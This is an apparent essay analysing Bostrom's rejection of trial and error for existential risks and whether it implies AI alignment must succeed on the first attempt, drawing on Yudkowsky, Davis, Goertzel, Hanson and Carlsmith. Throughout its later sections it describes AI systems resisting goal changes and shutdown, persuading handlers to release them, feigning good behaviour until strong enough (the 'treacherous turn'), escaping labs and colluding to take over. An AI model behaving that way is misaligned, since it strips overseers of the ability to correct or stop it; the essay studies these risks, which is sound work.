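But the method has limits. Morone and Woodhouse studied only accidents with civilian technologies in one country, and were concerned with threats that might cause thousands of deaths a year. They left out deliberate harm. Air locks and weakened bacteria would not stop somebody from misusing published research such as the mousepox work.

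### The price of foresight

People have to rely more on foresight when they cannot contain the worst accident. Early designers of American nuclear reactors expected a strong building to contain the radiation if the core melted. From the mid-1960s, reactors became too large for anyone to guarantee this, so regulators concentrated on preventing meltdowns. They then had to estimate the frequency of such meltdowns without a record of past ones.

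In 1982, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident of any kind. About five people in ten thousand died in accidents each year. For a reactor with 200 people living within a mile, the limit on the expected number of deaths a year was therefore

200 × 0.0005 × 0.001 = 0.0001

or one death in ten thousand years. An industry of 100 reactors like this would meet the goal if it had one accident a century that killed one person. By the same standard, it could have an accident that killed ten people once in a thousand years. As Morone and Woodhouse point out, it would take hundreds of years of experience to show that reactors were that safe.

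Reactors hardly ever melt down, so engineers estimate the risk using fault tree analysis. They list the sequences of failures that could lead to a serious accident, estimate how likely each failure is, calculate the probability of each sequence, and add up the results. Pumps, pipes and power supplies fail often enough for engineers to study them. But the total will be too low if the engineers miss a sequence, or if a single fault disables two safety systems they thought were independent.

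A 1975 study of reactor safety estimated the probability of the worst plausible accident at one in a billion per reactor per year. The American Physical Society, among others, replied that such accidents could be considerably more likely, and experts were still arguing about it ten years later. Existential disasters are harder to forecast, because some of the technologies that might cause them do not exist yet, so there is no data on how often their parts fail.

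Prevention also costs money that people could have spent on other kinds of safety. Morone and Woodhouse cite estimates that highway safety programmes cost about $140,000 per life saved, while devices that remove hydrogen from nuclear reactors cost $3 billion per life saved. The Hudson Institute's *Technological Innovation Mistakes of Omission and Commission* observes that it is easy to ignore the harm, including moral harm, that comes from holding back a useful technology.

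This objection holds even if Bostrom is right that nobody can learn from an existential disaster, because people may also be bad at predicting one. Poor forecasts would make any particular expensive precaution harder to justify, though they would not make trial and error more feasible. Bostrom can reply that the stakes are high enough for even a small reduction in risk to be worth a great deal. But he still needs some reason to think the precaution reduces the risk, and he has to count the lives that a delayed technology might have saved.

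### The proactionary principle

Some of Bostrom's fellow transhumanists also defended trial and error. Max More's *The Proactionary Principle* drew on discussions at the Extropy Institute's Vital Progress Summit in February 2004. That May, Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* presented More's principle as an answer to people who used the precautionary principle to oppose stem cell therapies and longer, healthier lives.

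More argues that people's freedom to develop new technology is so valuable that anyone who wants to restrict it must justify doing so. In *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), a later version, he accuses supporters of the precautionary principle of imagining the worst case for a new technology while assuming that nothing bad will happen without it. He thinks they would have stopped earlier generations from chlorinating water or using X-rays. He believes people should be proactive, which he says involves "not only anticipating before acting, but learning by acting."

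Bostrom also calls for a proactive approach, but he means acting to prevent a disaster. More is thinking mostly of technologies whose side effects people can repair or pay compensation for, and he offers several rules for deciding which threats deserve attention.

These rules conflict when applied to existential risks. Under them, people should deal with known threats before hypothetical ones and immediate threats before distant ones, which would give most existential risks low priority. But people should also put irreversible effects ahead of temporary ones. And when a harmful technology has benefits, they should discount the harm by how easily they can adapt to it. No one can adapt to extinction, so it should not be discounted at all. More does not explain what to do about a threat that is distant, uncertain and irreversible.

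Max More would consider restrictions only if the possible harm were both severe and significantly probable. Bostrom thought that even a one per cent chance of an existential disaster would deserve very serious attention. If More accepts that one per cent is significant when everyone might die, they may largely agree about when to act. They would still disagree about who bears the burden of proof and how much to trust estimates of the probability.

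### Can humanity recover?

The sociologist Steve Fuller, a supporter of the proactionary principle, criticizes Bostrom in an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He calls Bostrom's outlook "precautionary rather than proactionary" and says Bostrom severely underestimates people's capacity to adapt. Fuller thinks a disaster is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it.

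In another essay on the IEET site, Fuller argues that people lack the power to destroy everyone and are strong enough to recover from their mistakes. He recommends following the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, who asked how people could rebuild after a nuclear war that had killed perhaps a quarter to a half of the world's population. Kahn wanted to develop the technologies for rebuilding before such a war. Fuller says that people would benefit from these technologies even if the war never came, and traces the internet to this sort of preparation.

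He adds that survivors of a catastrophe might rebuild quickly. Countries that industrialized late could learn from earlier ones and skip some steps, and he expects survivors to have a similar advantage. They would do best with equipment that is easy to repair, because people cannot design for every disaster in advance.

Fuller's claim about recovery differs from the objection that foresight is costly and unreliable. A disaster from which people can recover fully is not existential under Bostrom's definition, so his principle does not apply to it. Fuller may be right that writers have exaggerated how many disasters would be existential, but he has not shown how anyone could learn from an existential disaster.

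The Cold War also does not show that people would recover. Fuller himself notes that none of its worst cases happened, so nobody had to rebuild after one. Bostrom had already considered whether people could rebuild after an all-out nuclear war, and was unsure. Kahn's preparations are also proactive in Bostrom's sense, because people would have to pay for them before the disaster. They might make an otherwise terminal failure survivable, which is a good reason to make them whether or not Fuller is right about the odds.

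Fuller also argues that people often change their lives to suit a new technology, and that later generations may be glad of changes that earlier ones would have hated. If humans merged with machines, for example, he thinks they might have moved to a new form without losing anything essential. This argument could affect whether an outcome counts as a loss of humanity's potential, but it would not apply if nobody survived in any form.

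### Exceptional measures

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk themselves, are more concerned about what people might do in the name of preventing it. *Democratising Risk* (2024) argues that the field's dominant approach, which they trace to Bostrom's early papers, treats avoiding existential disaster as an overwhelming duty that may call for "exceptional actions." They cite as an example a later paper in which Bostrom argued for extreme surveillance and policing to protect humanity from dangerous technologies, a system that an authoritarian government could take over.

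Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the possibility that a response will do more harm than good, and they doubt that forecasters know enough to rule it out. Economists struggle to predict a country's output even a year ahead, so nobody should be very confident about which disasters would permanently change the course of history.

Cremer and Kemp would also separate the study of extinction from arguments about which futures are good, and involve many more people in choosing which risks to take. Bostrom counts a permanent end to technological progress as an existential disaster, but people who do not share his hopes for posthumanity might be content with a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years. Cremer and Kemp also want researchers to pay more attention to smaller global catastrophes, which can reveal weaknesses in society that could make a larger disaster worse.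 This challenges Bostrom's assumption that milder disasters will not teach people enough.

Bostrom partly answers the charge about exceptional measures in his 2002 paper. He allows force only as a last resort, and needs several further assumptions to justify it.

His definition of existential risk gives him a stronger reply, because it covers permanent world governments as well as extinction. Anyone who follows Maxipok therefore has to weigh any protection surveillance provides against the chance that it will produce such a government. The rejection of trial and error also applies to surveillance, because people might not get a second chance to design the system if the first one went wrong.

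This answers the charge that Bostrom's principle by itself permits drastic measures. It does not settle who would compare the risks, and Cremer and Kemp are right that a definition cannot stop a government from exaggerating a threat to justify measures it wanted anyway.

### What both sides can accept

Wildavsky wants people to sample the unknown in small doses, and Morone and Woodhouse want them to take precautions against the worst outcome before they start. Bostrom rejects trial and error for existential disasters but does not object to learning from limited epidemics. Even Fuller defends trial and error by arguing that people can recover from their mistakes. All of them could accept that people should use trial and error only where they can survive the errors.

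They would still disagree about which errors those are, and people often have to decide before they know. When Berg cancelled his experiment, nobody could say whether it might start an epidemic. Scientists could begin learning before they answered that question, because they could use weak bacteria and sealed laboratories. For other technologies, there may be no precaution that makes the first mistake safe.

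People may also learn too little from a test they can survive. Engineers had feared that letting water boil in a reactor would make it unstable. In the early 1950s, they deliberately let water boil in small experimental reactors, found that the reactors stayed stable, and went on to design power plants that used boiling water. But Morone and Woodhouse doubt that engineers could settle how dangerous a meltdown is by causing one on purpose in a remote place. A meltdown can follow many courses, so even several deliberate meltdowns would probably leave the most important questions unanswered.

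## How early writers applied the principle to superintelligence

Superintelligence takes up very little of the 2002 paper, and its entry in the list of bangs is one paragraph long. Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction, and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth out of eleven. It came after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody will shut down.

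Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper "Existential Risks" describes a scenario in which people create "the first superintelligent entity" and mistakenly give it goals that cause it to wipe out humanity. Bostrom assumes that its "enormous intellectual advantage" would make it powerful enough to do this. People might, for example, turn a subgoal, which the system should pursue only as a means to another goal, into a supergoal, which it pursues for its own sake. In Bostrom's illustration, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

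### What Bostrom assumed in 2002

Bostrom does not argue in this entry that intelligence would bring so much power. He comes closest later in the paper, when he discusses "uploads," human minds transferred to a computer. An upload could make itself smarter, then use that added intelligence to improve itself further. If this happened suddenly, one upload could become superhuman while everyone else stayed roughly as they were. Bostrom says only that its superiority "may well" give it correspondingly great power.

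He also does not explain why people could not learn to avoid the mistake by first making it in less capable machines. In a footnote, he calls the chance that robots of roughly human intelligence will exterminate humanity in a conventional war "extremely small." If he is right, people might survive many failures and be able to study them before building superintelligence, but he does not discuss this possibility.

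Bostrom also lists superintelligence among the shrieks, noting in one sentence that a badly programmed one might take over and carry out its faulty goals. In another of his scenarios the programming works, but a small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals, so the future reflects only that group's peculiar values. This could be an existential disaster even though the superintelligence would be aligned with its makers.

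Bostrom does not mention trial and error in any of these passages. He rejects it in general terms near the beginning of the paper and again when he discusses policy, but he works out the consequences in detail only for nanotechnology. He suggests having experts review hazardous physics experiments in advance, but he suggests no such review for AI projects. The 2002 principle covers superintelligence because he lists superintelligence as an existential risk. He does not use the principle to argue that people will get only one attempt at making a superintelligence safe.

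### Why Bostrom wanted superintelligence early

It may seem strange to reject trial and error for existential risks and also want one of those risks to arrive early, because hurrying leaves less time for foresight.

Bostrom answers that people will have to face the dangers of superintelligence "at some point no matter what," so waiting does not avoid them. A superintelligence could advise people on policy and help with other threats. For example, it could speed up nanotechnology, which would shorten the dangerous period in which people can build replicators but cannot yet defend against them. But getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. He allows one main exception, because it might be important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds, which nanotechnology would make much easier.

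Bostrom (2003) argues more explicitly in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that people may avoid the risk from nanotechnology altogether if superintelligence comes first, but have to survive the risks from both if nanotechnology comes first.

He gives no numbers, but some made-up ones show how the argument works. Let n be the chance that nanotechnology causes an existential disaster if it comes first, and s the chance that superintelligence causes one. Suppose also that a successful superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology completely. The total risk is then s if superintelligence comes first. If nanotechnology comes first, the total risk is

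n + (1 − n)s

because people face the second danger only if they survive the first. If n is 10 per cent and s is 20 per cent, the total is 20 per cent with superintelligence first and 28 per cent with nanotechnology first.

This calculation assumes that s stays the same whenever superintelligence arrives. If its makers could use the extra years to make it safer, hurrying would increase the risk. With the same numbers, superintelligence should still come first if hurrying raises its risk from 20 per cent to 25 per cent, but not if the risk rises to 30 per cent. The argument therefore depends on how much people could learn by waiting.

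Bostrom concludes that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" would minimize the overall risk. He says that superintelligence, if feasible, will probably arrive sooner or later, so people will probably have to take the "gamble" one day. Someone who thought people could put it off indefinitely would have much less reason to hurry. Bostrom does not say what people should do if great care takes several decades.

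Delay has other drawbacks. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could help eliminate disease and poverty and let people live indefinitely. In 2002, he noted that if a good future must include as many as possible of the people then alive, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would be an existential disaster, because most of them would have died. He left open whether a good future must include them.

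His position is therefore consistent. Rejecting trial and error means people should prepare before they build a superintelligence, but it does not determine how long they should prepare.

### How a mistaken goal would last

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom argues for several claims he had assumed the year before. He first argues that the designers would choose the machine's original motives, which could be almost anything because an artificial mind need not want what people want. Its only goal could be to serve humanity or to make as many paperclips as possible.

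Bostrom next argues that the first superintelligence would probably be very powerful. It could invent new technologies, perhaps including weapons able to disarm a nuclear power safely. It might also arrive suddenly. He thinks getting from the AI of 2003 to human-level AI is much harder than getting from human-level AI to superintelligence, so the last stage might take days rather than years. The first superintelligence might then have no rivals, and could kill or persuade anyone who tried to interfere with it.

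Even if a superintelligence ran on an isolated computer and could communicate only by text, it might persuade its handlers to let it out. Bostrom cites as preliminary evidence an experiment by Yudkowsky in which a person played the part of the machine. The experiment shows, at most, that a person can talk some people into letting the machine out, but a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive.

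The most important step in the argument is that a machine will normally refuse to change its top goal. If its goal is X, it will judge a switch to Y by how well the switch serves X, and a machine pursuing Y would be less likely to bring X about. Bostrom compares this to friendship, since someone who really cares about you also wants to keep caring about you.

Bostrom presents this as good news, since a superintelligence that starts out friendly will not deliberately stop being friendly. But the same reasoning applies to one that starts out with the goal of making paperclips, which he says would resist "with all its might" any attempt to change that goal. If a well-meaning team made a big mistake in the goal system, the machine might turn the whole Earth, and then increasing parts of space, into paperclip factories. The machine could still receive a correction, unlike the Viking 1 lander,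 but it would have a reason to reject it.

Bostrom also mentions a subtler failure, in which people get something that looks desirable now but turns out to be "a false utopia" where things essential to human flourishing have been irreversibly lost. They might not notice the mistake until it was too late to fix it.

He does suggest some protection against badly worded instructions. The designers would not always have to define a goal in detail, because they could ask the superintelligence to work out what they meant. This might well prevent the accident with the mathematical problem, but it works only if the designers have already succeeded in giving the machine the goal of doing what they mean.

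Bostrom acknowledges that the argument about lasting goals also has a limit. It need not apply to people, who have competing drives and may have no top goal at all. It does apply to a superintelligence with one clearly identified top goal, and Bostrom recommends building superintelligence that way so that its friendliness will last. The drawback is that the more firmly a machine holds its original goal, the harder it is for anyone to correct a mistake in that goal.

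Bostrom bases his warning about superintelligence on claims about how designers set goals, how machines keep them, and how much power a superior intellect would have. His argument does not depend on the general claim that people cannot learn from existential disasters. He does warn against assuming that people can predict the arrival of superintelligence from the history of other technologies, but he also bases that warning on features of artificial minds, such as how easily people could copy them.

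### "Get it right the first time"

Bostrom's 2002 paper refers readers to an early version of a book-length work on Friendly AI for a fuller analysis of badly chosen goals. The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), appeared in June 2001, the same year Bostrom produced the first version of his paper. Yudkowsky borrows Bostrom's definition of existential risk and points out that badly programmed superintelligence is fourth on Bostrom's list.

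Yudkowsky also comes very close to the first-try claim. He wants designers to make what he calls conservative assumptions, in the engineer's sense of the term. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue should assume half as many users as expected, but an engineer designing the bridge should assume ten times the expected number, most of them driving fifteen-ton trucks.

One of Yudkowsky's conservative assumptions for Friendly AI is "Get it right the first time," meaning that the first version to surpass human intelligence must contain no "nonrecoverable errors." He contrasts this with the more comfortable assumption that somebody can always pull the plug if something goes wrong.

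Yudkowsky's other assumptions explain why he thinks nobody could. He says designers should assume a "hard takeoff," in which an AI that can rewrite itself reaches superintelligence within weeks or hours. They should also assume that it will have its own advanced nanotechnology, and so will not need to cooperate with people. He recommends these assumptions for safety, but he also thinks an extremely rapid takeoff is most likely.

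The word "nonrecoverable" matters because Yudkowsky calls programmer error "nearly certain" and tries to design an AI that would help people correct it. He separates three problems: getting the AI to make a particular decision well, enabling it to learn what friendliness is, and making it want to learn. He thinks only the last is unique to Friendly AI. If programmers solve it, they can survive many mistakes about the details.

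Part of his solution is for the AI to treat what programmers tell it as evidence about what its goals should be, not as the goals themselves. Suppose a programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects the spelling. The AI should learn that the programmer had something in mind and mistyped it. Later, it should learn that programmers can also make mistakes in their thinking, and learn to look for the reasons behind their instructions.

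This differs from the fixed top goal that Bostrom recommended two years later, because an AI that is unsure whether it has the right goal has a reason to accept corrections. But the AI has to keep wanting to be corrected. Yudkowsky writes, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

He also proposes a way to give programmers more time. Suppose an AI normally makes about 1,000 improvements to itself each day. A counter could stop it from improving itself further after 50,000 improvements if the programmers hadn't yet checked its progress, and shut it down if it somehow reached 51,000. The program should update the counter after every improvement, because checking once an hour might be too slow.

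The counter would give people a chance to observe a problem and correct it, two of the things that trial and error requires. Yudkowsky recommends it for any AI that can improve itself, but calls it a "makeshift safeguard." It would miss a takeoff that consisted of a few very large improvements. A more mature AI would also notice that somebody had switched off its self-improvement, and might not cooperate unless it understood and accepted the reason, so the counter becomes less reliable as the AI becomes more dangerous.

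Yudkowsky argues more generally that people should always take an existential risk seriously. His example is Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could improve its own methods. He thinks Lenat took a real but tiny risk of a hard takeoff when he first switched it on. As far as Yudkowsky knows, nobody considered that danger. Before the first atomic test, by contrast, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and Yudkowsky reports that the supposed probability was only three in a million.

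This argument is very close to Bostrom's case for foresight. It gives people a reason to check a new kind of AI for danger before they switch it on, even if it will probably be harmless. But Yudkowsky's demand that they get it right the first time depends on his claims about how quickly an AI could improve and how little anyone could do to stop it.

Like Bostrom, Yudkowsky wanted AI to come before nanotechnology. He argued that faster computers reduce the skill needed to build an AI but do not make it easier to make one friendly. After a long delay, people might therefore be able to build an AI without knowing how to make it friendly. He preferred to develop Friendly AI soon after AI became feasible.

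He worried that fear would lead people to choose badly. They might prefer a plan with a 5 per cent chance of avoiding existential risk entirely, and a 95 per cent chance of leaving them with a 90 per cent risk, to a plan that would certainly leave them with a 20 per cent risk. The first plan carries a total risk of 85.5 per cent, more than four times that of the second.

### From 2001 to *Superintelligence*

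Yudkowsky seems to have been more hopeful in those years than he later became. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew him at the time, recalls in a review article on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that Yudkowsky appeared to be hoping to solve the problem of Friendly AI himself, well before anyone built an unfriendly one (Goertzel, 2015). Goertzel says that Yudkowsky gradually became more impressed by how hard it was to define friendliness and to keep an AI friendly as it grew more intelligent.

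Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky (2006) began a draft of the chapter by saying that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it." He then argued that an AI's intelligence might increase very suddenly, so a method for making it friendly cannot depend on programmers being able to monitor or rewrite it against its will. As in 2001, he based the warning on claims about AI in particular.

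Bostrom stated the first-try claim most directly in the preface to his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that people will apparently get only one chance to solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence, because an unfriendly one, once it existed, would stop them from replacing it or changing its preferences.

This is a different reason from the one he gave in 2002, when he defined existential disasters as permanent. In 2014, he explained that this particular disaster would be permanent because the machine would not let people fix it, even if they were still alive and knew exactly what was wrong with it. This is essentially the 2003 argument about power and lasting goals.

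### Davis and the off switch

The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought that Bostrom had greatly exaggerated that power. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) praises the book's opening survey of how people might create superintelligence but rejects much of the rest. According to Davis, Bostrom expects an AI to go from human-level to immensely greater intelligence within a few years, and quite possibly within hours or minutes.

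Davis objects that this treats intelligence as a single quantity that can increase almost without limit. A faster machine saves time, but a slower one could do the same work if people were willing to wait. More intelligence also may not bring much more power. Bostrom noted that a fairly small increase in brain size had given humans enormous power over the world, but Davis replies that a much larger increase, before humans appeared, had no such effect. A superintelligence might exceed a person in intelligence as an elephant exceeds a mouse, without having much more power over the world.

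Davis's first point seems weaker than his second. If an AI can think for a year while its makers think for a day, the time it saves may let it act before they can respond. But Davis is right that a large lead in intelligence does not automatically enable a machine to defeat eight billion people. Bostrom's claim that people will get only one chance depends on something close to the assumption that it does.

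Davis also thinks people could keep a way to correct their mistakes. Because they would build the machine, they could put a device inside it that would cut the power or set off a small grenade when it received a signal. He thinks they could hide the details so that the machine probably could not discover them and certainly could not stop the device from working.

A working off switch would make many otherwise terminal failures survivable. But somebody has to notice the failure and be willing to use the switch in time, and Bostrom had argued in 2003 that a superintelligence could be very persuasive. Davis himself admits that "something can always go wrong," and that somebody foolish or malicious might build a machine that controlled its own switch.

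For this reason, Davis would not object to rules, similar to the Asilomar guidelines for recombinant DNA, that stopped AI research far short of human intelligence. He objects to Bostrom's assumption that nearly all-powerful machines are coming and that people can only try to give them the right morals. He can agree that people should avoid an experiment they might not survive, without accepting that they will have to conduct one.

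Davis is also more optimistic about making an AI behave morally. An AI good enough to manipulate people would need to understand what they consider right and wrong, and he doesn't see why it would then be hard to make it behave accordingly. He suggests telling it not to do anything that most of a chosen group of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. They have to be dead so that the AI cannot manipulate their preferences. Yudkowsky had already given a reason for doubt in 2001, when he separated the ability to learn what friendliness is from the desire to learn it, since an AI may have the ability without the desire.

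### Could people learn from weaker AI?

Goertzel had more sympathy for these ideas than Davis did. In 2001, he called *Creating Friendly AI* "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years." By 2015, he thought that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had some logical basis for their fears but often exaggerated them. In his view, they showed that terrible outcomes were possible, but in informal writing they treated those outcomes as if they had been shown to be likely.

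He also thought they had mistaken the dangers of one kind of AI for the dangers of AI in general. They worried about machines that single-mindedly maximize a reward, but a mind might develop in an open-ended way, changing along with its surroundings. The paperclip example is much less convincing for a mind like that, although open-endedness might also make the mind harder to predict.

Goertzel adds that nobody knows much about what the first AI systems with general intelligence will be like, so nobody can be very confident about their risks. In a 2010 blog post, he had proposed that researchers build early, limited systems, study how they behave, and develop a theory of AI ethics from what they observe. On this view, Yudkowsky and Bostrom were trying to work out from first principles what people could learn only by experiment.

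Yudkowsky's 2001 work already contains much of a reply. He wanted designers to assume that an AI could hide unfriendly thoughts if it tried. He also expected almost all safeguards suited to a young AI to fail once it became superintelligent, even if its programmers had done everything right. He argued that a takeoff becomes possible once an AI has enough computing power and is good enough at rewriting itself, whether or not its programmers have finished teaching it to be friendly.

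Bostrom made a similar reply in *Superintelligence*, describing what he called the "treacherous turn." A weak AI with bad goals would have a reason to behave well, because people might otherwise shut it down or change it. It could wait to act on those goals until it was too strong for people to stop. Researchers might test it for years and see only good behaviour.

The possibility of deception is a serious problem for anyone who treats good behaviour as proof that an AI is safe, but it does not show that experiments are useless. An AI has to understand its situation and be fairly good at deception before it can fool anyone, and researchers might catch less capable systems trying to deceive them and doing it badly. The case against relying on experiments is strongest if AI moves quickly from being too weak to deceive people to being too strong for them to stop.

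The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one small AI project would suddenly overtake the rest of the world. He debated the question with Yudkowsky on their shared blog in 2008, and their exchanges were later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" refers to an AI rapidly making itself more intelligent.) Hanson argued that progress usually comes from many small innovations that spread among competing groups, and he expected AI to develop in much the same way.

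If Hanson was right, people would probably get more chances to learn, because they could watch many AI systems fail while other people and systems were still strong enough to contain the damage. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to redesign its own mind would differ from earlier innovations, because each improvement could make it better at finding the next. Neither could settle the matter by pointing to past technologies, since they disagreed about whether those technologies were a good guide.

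Goertzel was closer to Bostrom and Yudkowsky on speed. Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI in 2029 and a complete technological transformation of the world in 2045, and Goertzel expected the gap between them to be considerably shorter than sixteen years. Researchers could run many experiments in a few years, but they could do very little in the few days that Bostrom in 2003 had thought possible.

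## What the principle needs before it implies the first-try claim

Bostrom's 2002 principle implies the first-try claim only if a decisive attempt is coming and its failure would be an existential disaster in Bostrom's sense.

### The added premises

Written out in full, the argument looks something like this:

1. After a terminal failure, nobody can try again.
2. If people keep making AI systems more capable, one of those systems will be the first that could cause a terminal failure if its alignment failed.
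3. If its alignment did fail, that system would probably do something terminal unless somebody stopped it.
4. Nobody would notice the failure and reverse it in time.
5. Somebody will actually build and use such a system.

Conclusion: alignment must succeed at the first decisive attempt.

Only the opening line comes from the 2002 principle. The other four are claims about AI and the people who build it, and the early writers had to argue for them separately. All four also have to be true. Someone who gave each a 90 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all four only about a 66 per cent chance (0.9⁴). The remaining 34 per cent would include other bad outcomes, since people could misuse AI or lose control of it in ways this argument does not describe.

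### What happens without each premise

The 2002 principle would not apply if no AI system ever became able to disempower humanity. Misaligned systems might still do terrible harm, but people would survive to study it. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any system from gaining that ability by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any single system that turned on it. That would be difficult if one system could copy or improve itself very quickly, or if it started far ahead of the others.

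Restraining a superintelligence might also require help from other AI systems. People may need one superintelligence to defend their computers against another, or to check work they cannot follow. Carlsmith points out that the defenders and the system they are restraining might then be able to take over together, even if none of them could do it alone. He thinks this would be harder to prevent than a takeover by one system, although it would help to rely on tools that have no goals of their own and to deny the systems private channels for planning. If people could not prevent it, there would still be a decisive attempt, but it would be the first use of a group of systems rather than of a single one.

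Yudkowsky doubts that having several superintelligences would protect anyone. In *Irretrievability*, he argues that they could negotiate, and that they would all do better by dividing up the Earth's resources than by respecting a human legal order. But he assumes that people do not know how to align any of them. If some were aligned, those systems would have a reason to refuse the deal.

The premise that failure would probably be terminal is also questionable, because a misaligned system need not try to seize power. It might cheat on its tests, or pursue a muddled goal so badly that people noticed and replaced it. Yudkowsky considers it irrelevant that people can imagine harmless failures, since French generals could have imagined mistakes in the Maginot Line that would not have lost the war. He is right that the possibility of a harmless failure does not rule out terminal ones, but the size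 of the risk depends heavily on what proportion of failures are terminal.

A dangerous failure also becomes survivable if people can catch and reverse it, for example with the off switch that Davis proposed. Carlsmith describes a case in which this depends on timing. One AI system escapes from a laboratory, copies itself onto computers around the country and starts gathering power. Another system does the same in a different country, perhaps without knowing about the first. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have dealt with one before facing the other, but they may lose control of both if the escapes are a few days apart.

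Carlsmith suggests that a war or natural disaster could give many AI systems an opportunity to seize power at the same time, and that one system's visible attempt could encourage others to join in. Escapes could therefore coincide for reasons other than chance, and people who could reverse any one of them might be unable to reverse them all.

The first-try claim assumes that someone will make the attempt. Without that premise, it becomes a conditional: if anyone uses such a system, they must align it the first time. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the claim's strongest advocates, put the condition in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want to prevent the attempt, and call for an immediate, verified, worldwide halt to large-scale AI development.

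One fear is that even if some groups hold back from building an AI with general intelligence, another will go ahead. *On AGI Ruin*, a response to Yudkowsky's 2022 list, treats as central to his case the claim that once one group can build such an AI, others will soon be able to as well. People would then have to solve alignment both quickly and on the first try, which is much harder than doing either alone. The writer finds this plausible but is "in no way confident in it."

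One scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book shows that the premise can hold even when most people behave sensibly, because a decisive attempt takes only one group. A company tells the government that it has built a dangerous system, and cautious officials win the argument against using it to create a smarter one. Later, a foreign intelligence service steals a copy, and less careful people run it.

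### Three claims that sound alike

Even if all of the premises are true, they do not show that the attempt will fail. People often reach that conclusion by running together three claims:

- Nobody can try again after a terminal failure.
- Nobody can retry the decisive attempt if it fails.
- Nobody can learn anything useful before the decisive attempt.

The 2002 principle supports only the claim about terminal failures, which is true by definition. The claim about the decisive attempt follows once someone shows that failing it would be terminal. The claim about learning does not follow from either, because it depends on what people can learn from weaker systems and safer tests.

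Clara Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Asterisk Magazine* shows how easily the last two can merge. She took the book's statement that humanity gets only "one shot" to rest on an unstated assumption that present AI systems are too unlike superintelligence for present work to matter. She then argued that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will get more than one shot.

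*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to Collier's review, compares superintelligence to an asteroid detected too late for more than one attempt to deflect it. People already have spacecraft and a lot of relevant knowledge, but they still couldn't try again after a failure, because the impact would be global, lethal and irreversible.

This seems logically right. Gradual progress would give people more time to study weak systems, which the reply also describes as valuable. But a weak system that tries to take over and fails does not give anyone a second attempt with a system strong enough to succeed. Collier's point still affects how worried people should be, because someone who has practised enough on similar problems may need only one attempt at the real one.

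Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote that Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they cannot learn anything about it from earlier experiments and failures. Yudkowsky replies in *Irretrievability* that he never meant that people should learn nothing from earlier systems.

One reader defended Yudkowsky in the comments on *Irretrievability* by imagining a painter who asks whether she will sell enough pictures to pay this month's rent. Telling her that selling pictures brings in money would not help, because she already knows that. Other readers replied that the disagreement is then about quantities, which Yudkowsky's historical examples cannot settle.

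Carlsmith notes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as landing on the Moon. They practise where mistakes do less harm, and make the real attempt once they have good reason to expect it to succeed. He thinks much of the worry about first critical tries is a worry that people will not be able to do this with AI. The worry may be justified, but it rests on an additional claim about AI that does not follow from having only one decisive attempt.

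Calling an attempt "first" can involve the same hidden assumption. Another reader of *Irretrievability* pointed out that how much an attempt counts as a first try depends on how much it differs from all the earlier ones. Launching a rocket into orbit is very much a first try if no earlier rocket has left the atmosphere, but sending a new crew to the space station is hardly one if ten identical capsules have already made the trip and returned safely. A failure could kill the crew in either case, so the two cases differ in how much people have learned beforehand.

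### When some failures are survivable

A hypothetical example shows how much the risk can vary while the 2002 principle stays true. Suppose the first attempt to build an aligned AI fails with probability 0.5. After each survivable failure, people learn enough to halve the probability that the next attempt fails. They continue until they succeed or suffer a terminal failure, which counts as ruin.

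If every failure is terminal, people never get to use what they learn from one. The probability of ruin is then the probability that the first attempt fails, which is 0.50.

Now suppose that half of all failures are terminal:

| Attempt | Chance of getting this far | Chance that the attempt fails | Chance of ruin here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0.002 |
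| 4 | 0.002 | 0.0625 | 0.00006 |

Each figure in the last column is the chance of getting that far, times the chance of failing, times one half. The total is about 0.28. If only one failure in a hundred is terminal, the same calculation gives about 0.006.

The 2002 principle holds in all three cases, since nobody recovers from ruin, but it does not determine whether the probability of ruin is one in two or about one in 160. That depends on how often an alignment failure would be terminal, which the added premises address.

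The lower figures are mostly due to people surviving their early failures, and learning accounts for little of the difference. Even if people learned nothing and every attempt failed with probability 0.5, the probability of ruin would fall from 0.33 when half of failures were terminal to 0.01 when one in a hundred was.

Learning matters much more when the problem is hard. Suppose that the first attempt fails with probability 0.99 and that one failure in a hundred is terminal. People who learned nothing would need so many attempts that their chance of ruin before they succeeded would be about 0.5. If each survivable failure halved the probability that the next attempt fails, their chance of ruin would be about 0.016. This supports Wildavsky's case for trial and error, as long as nearly all of the errors are survivable.

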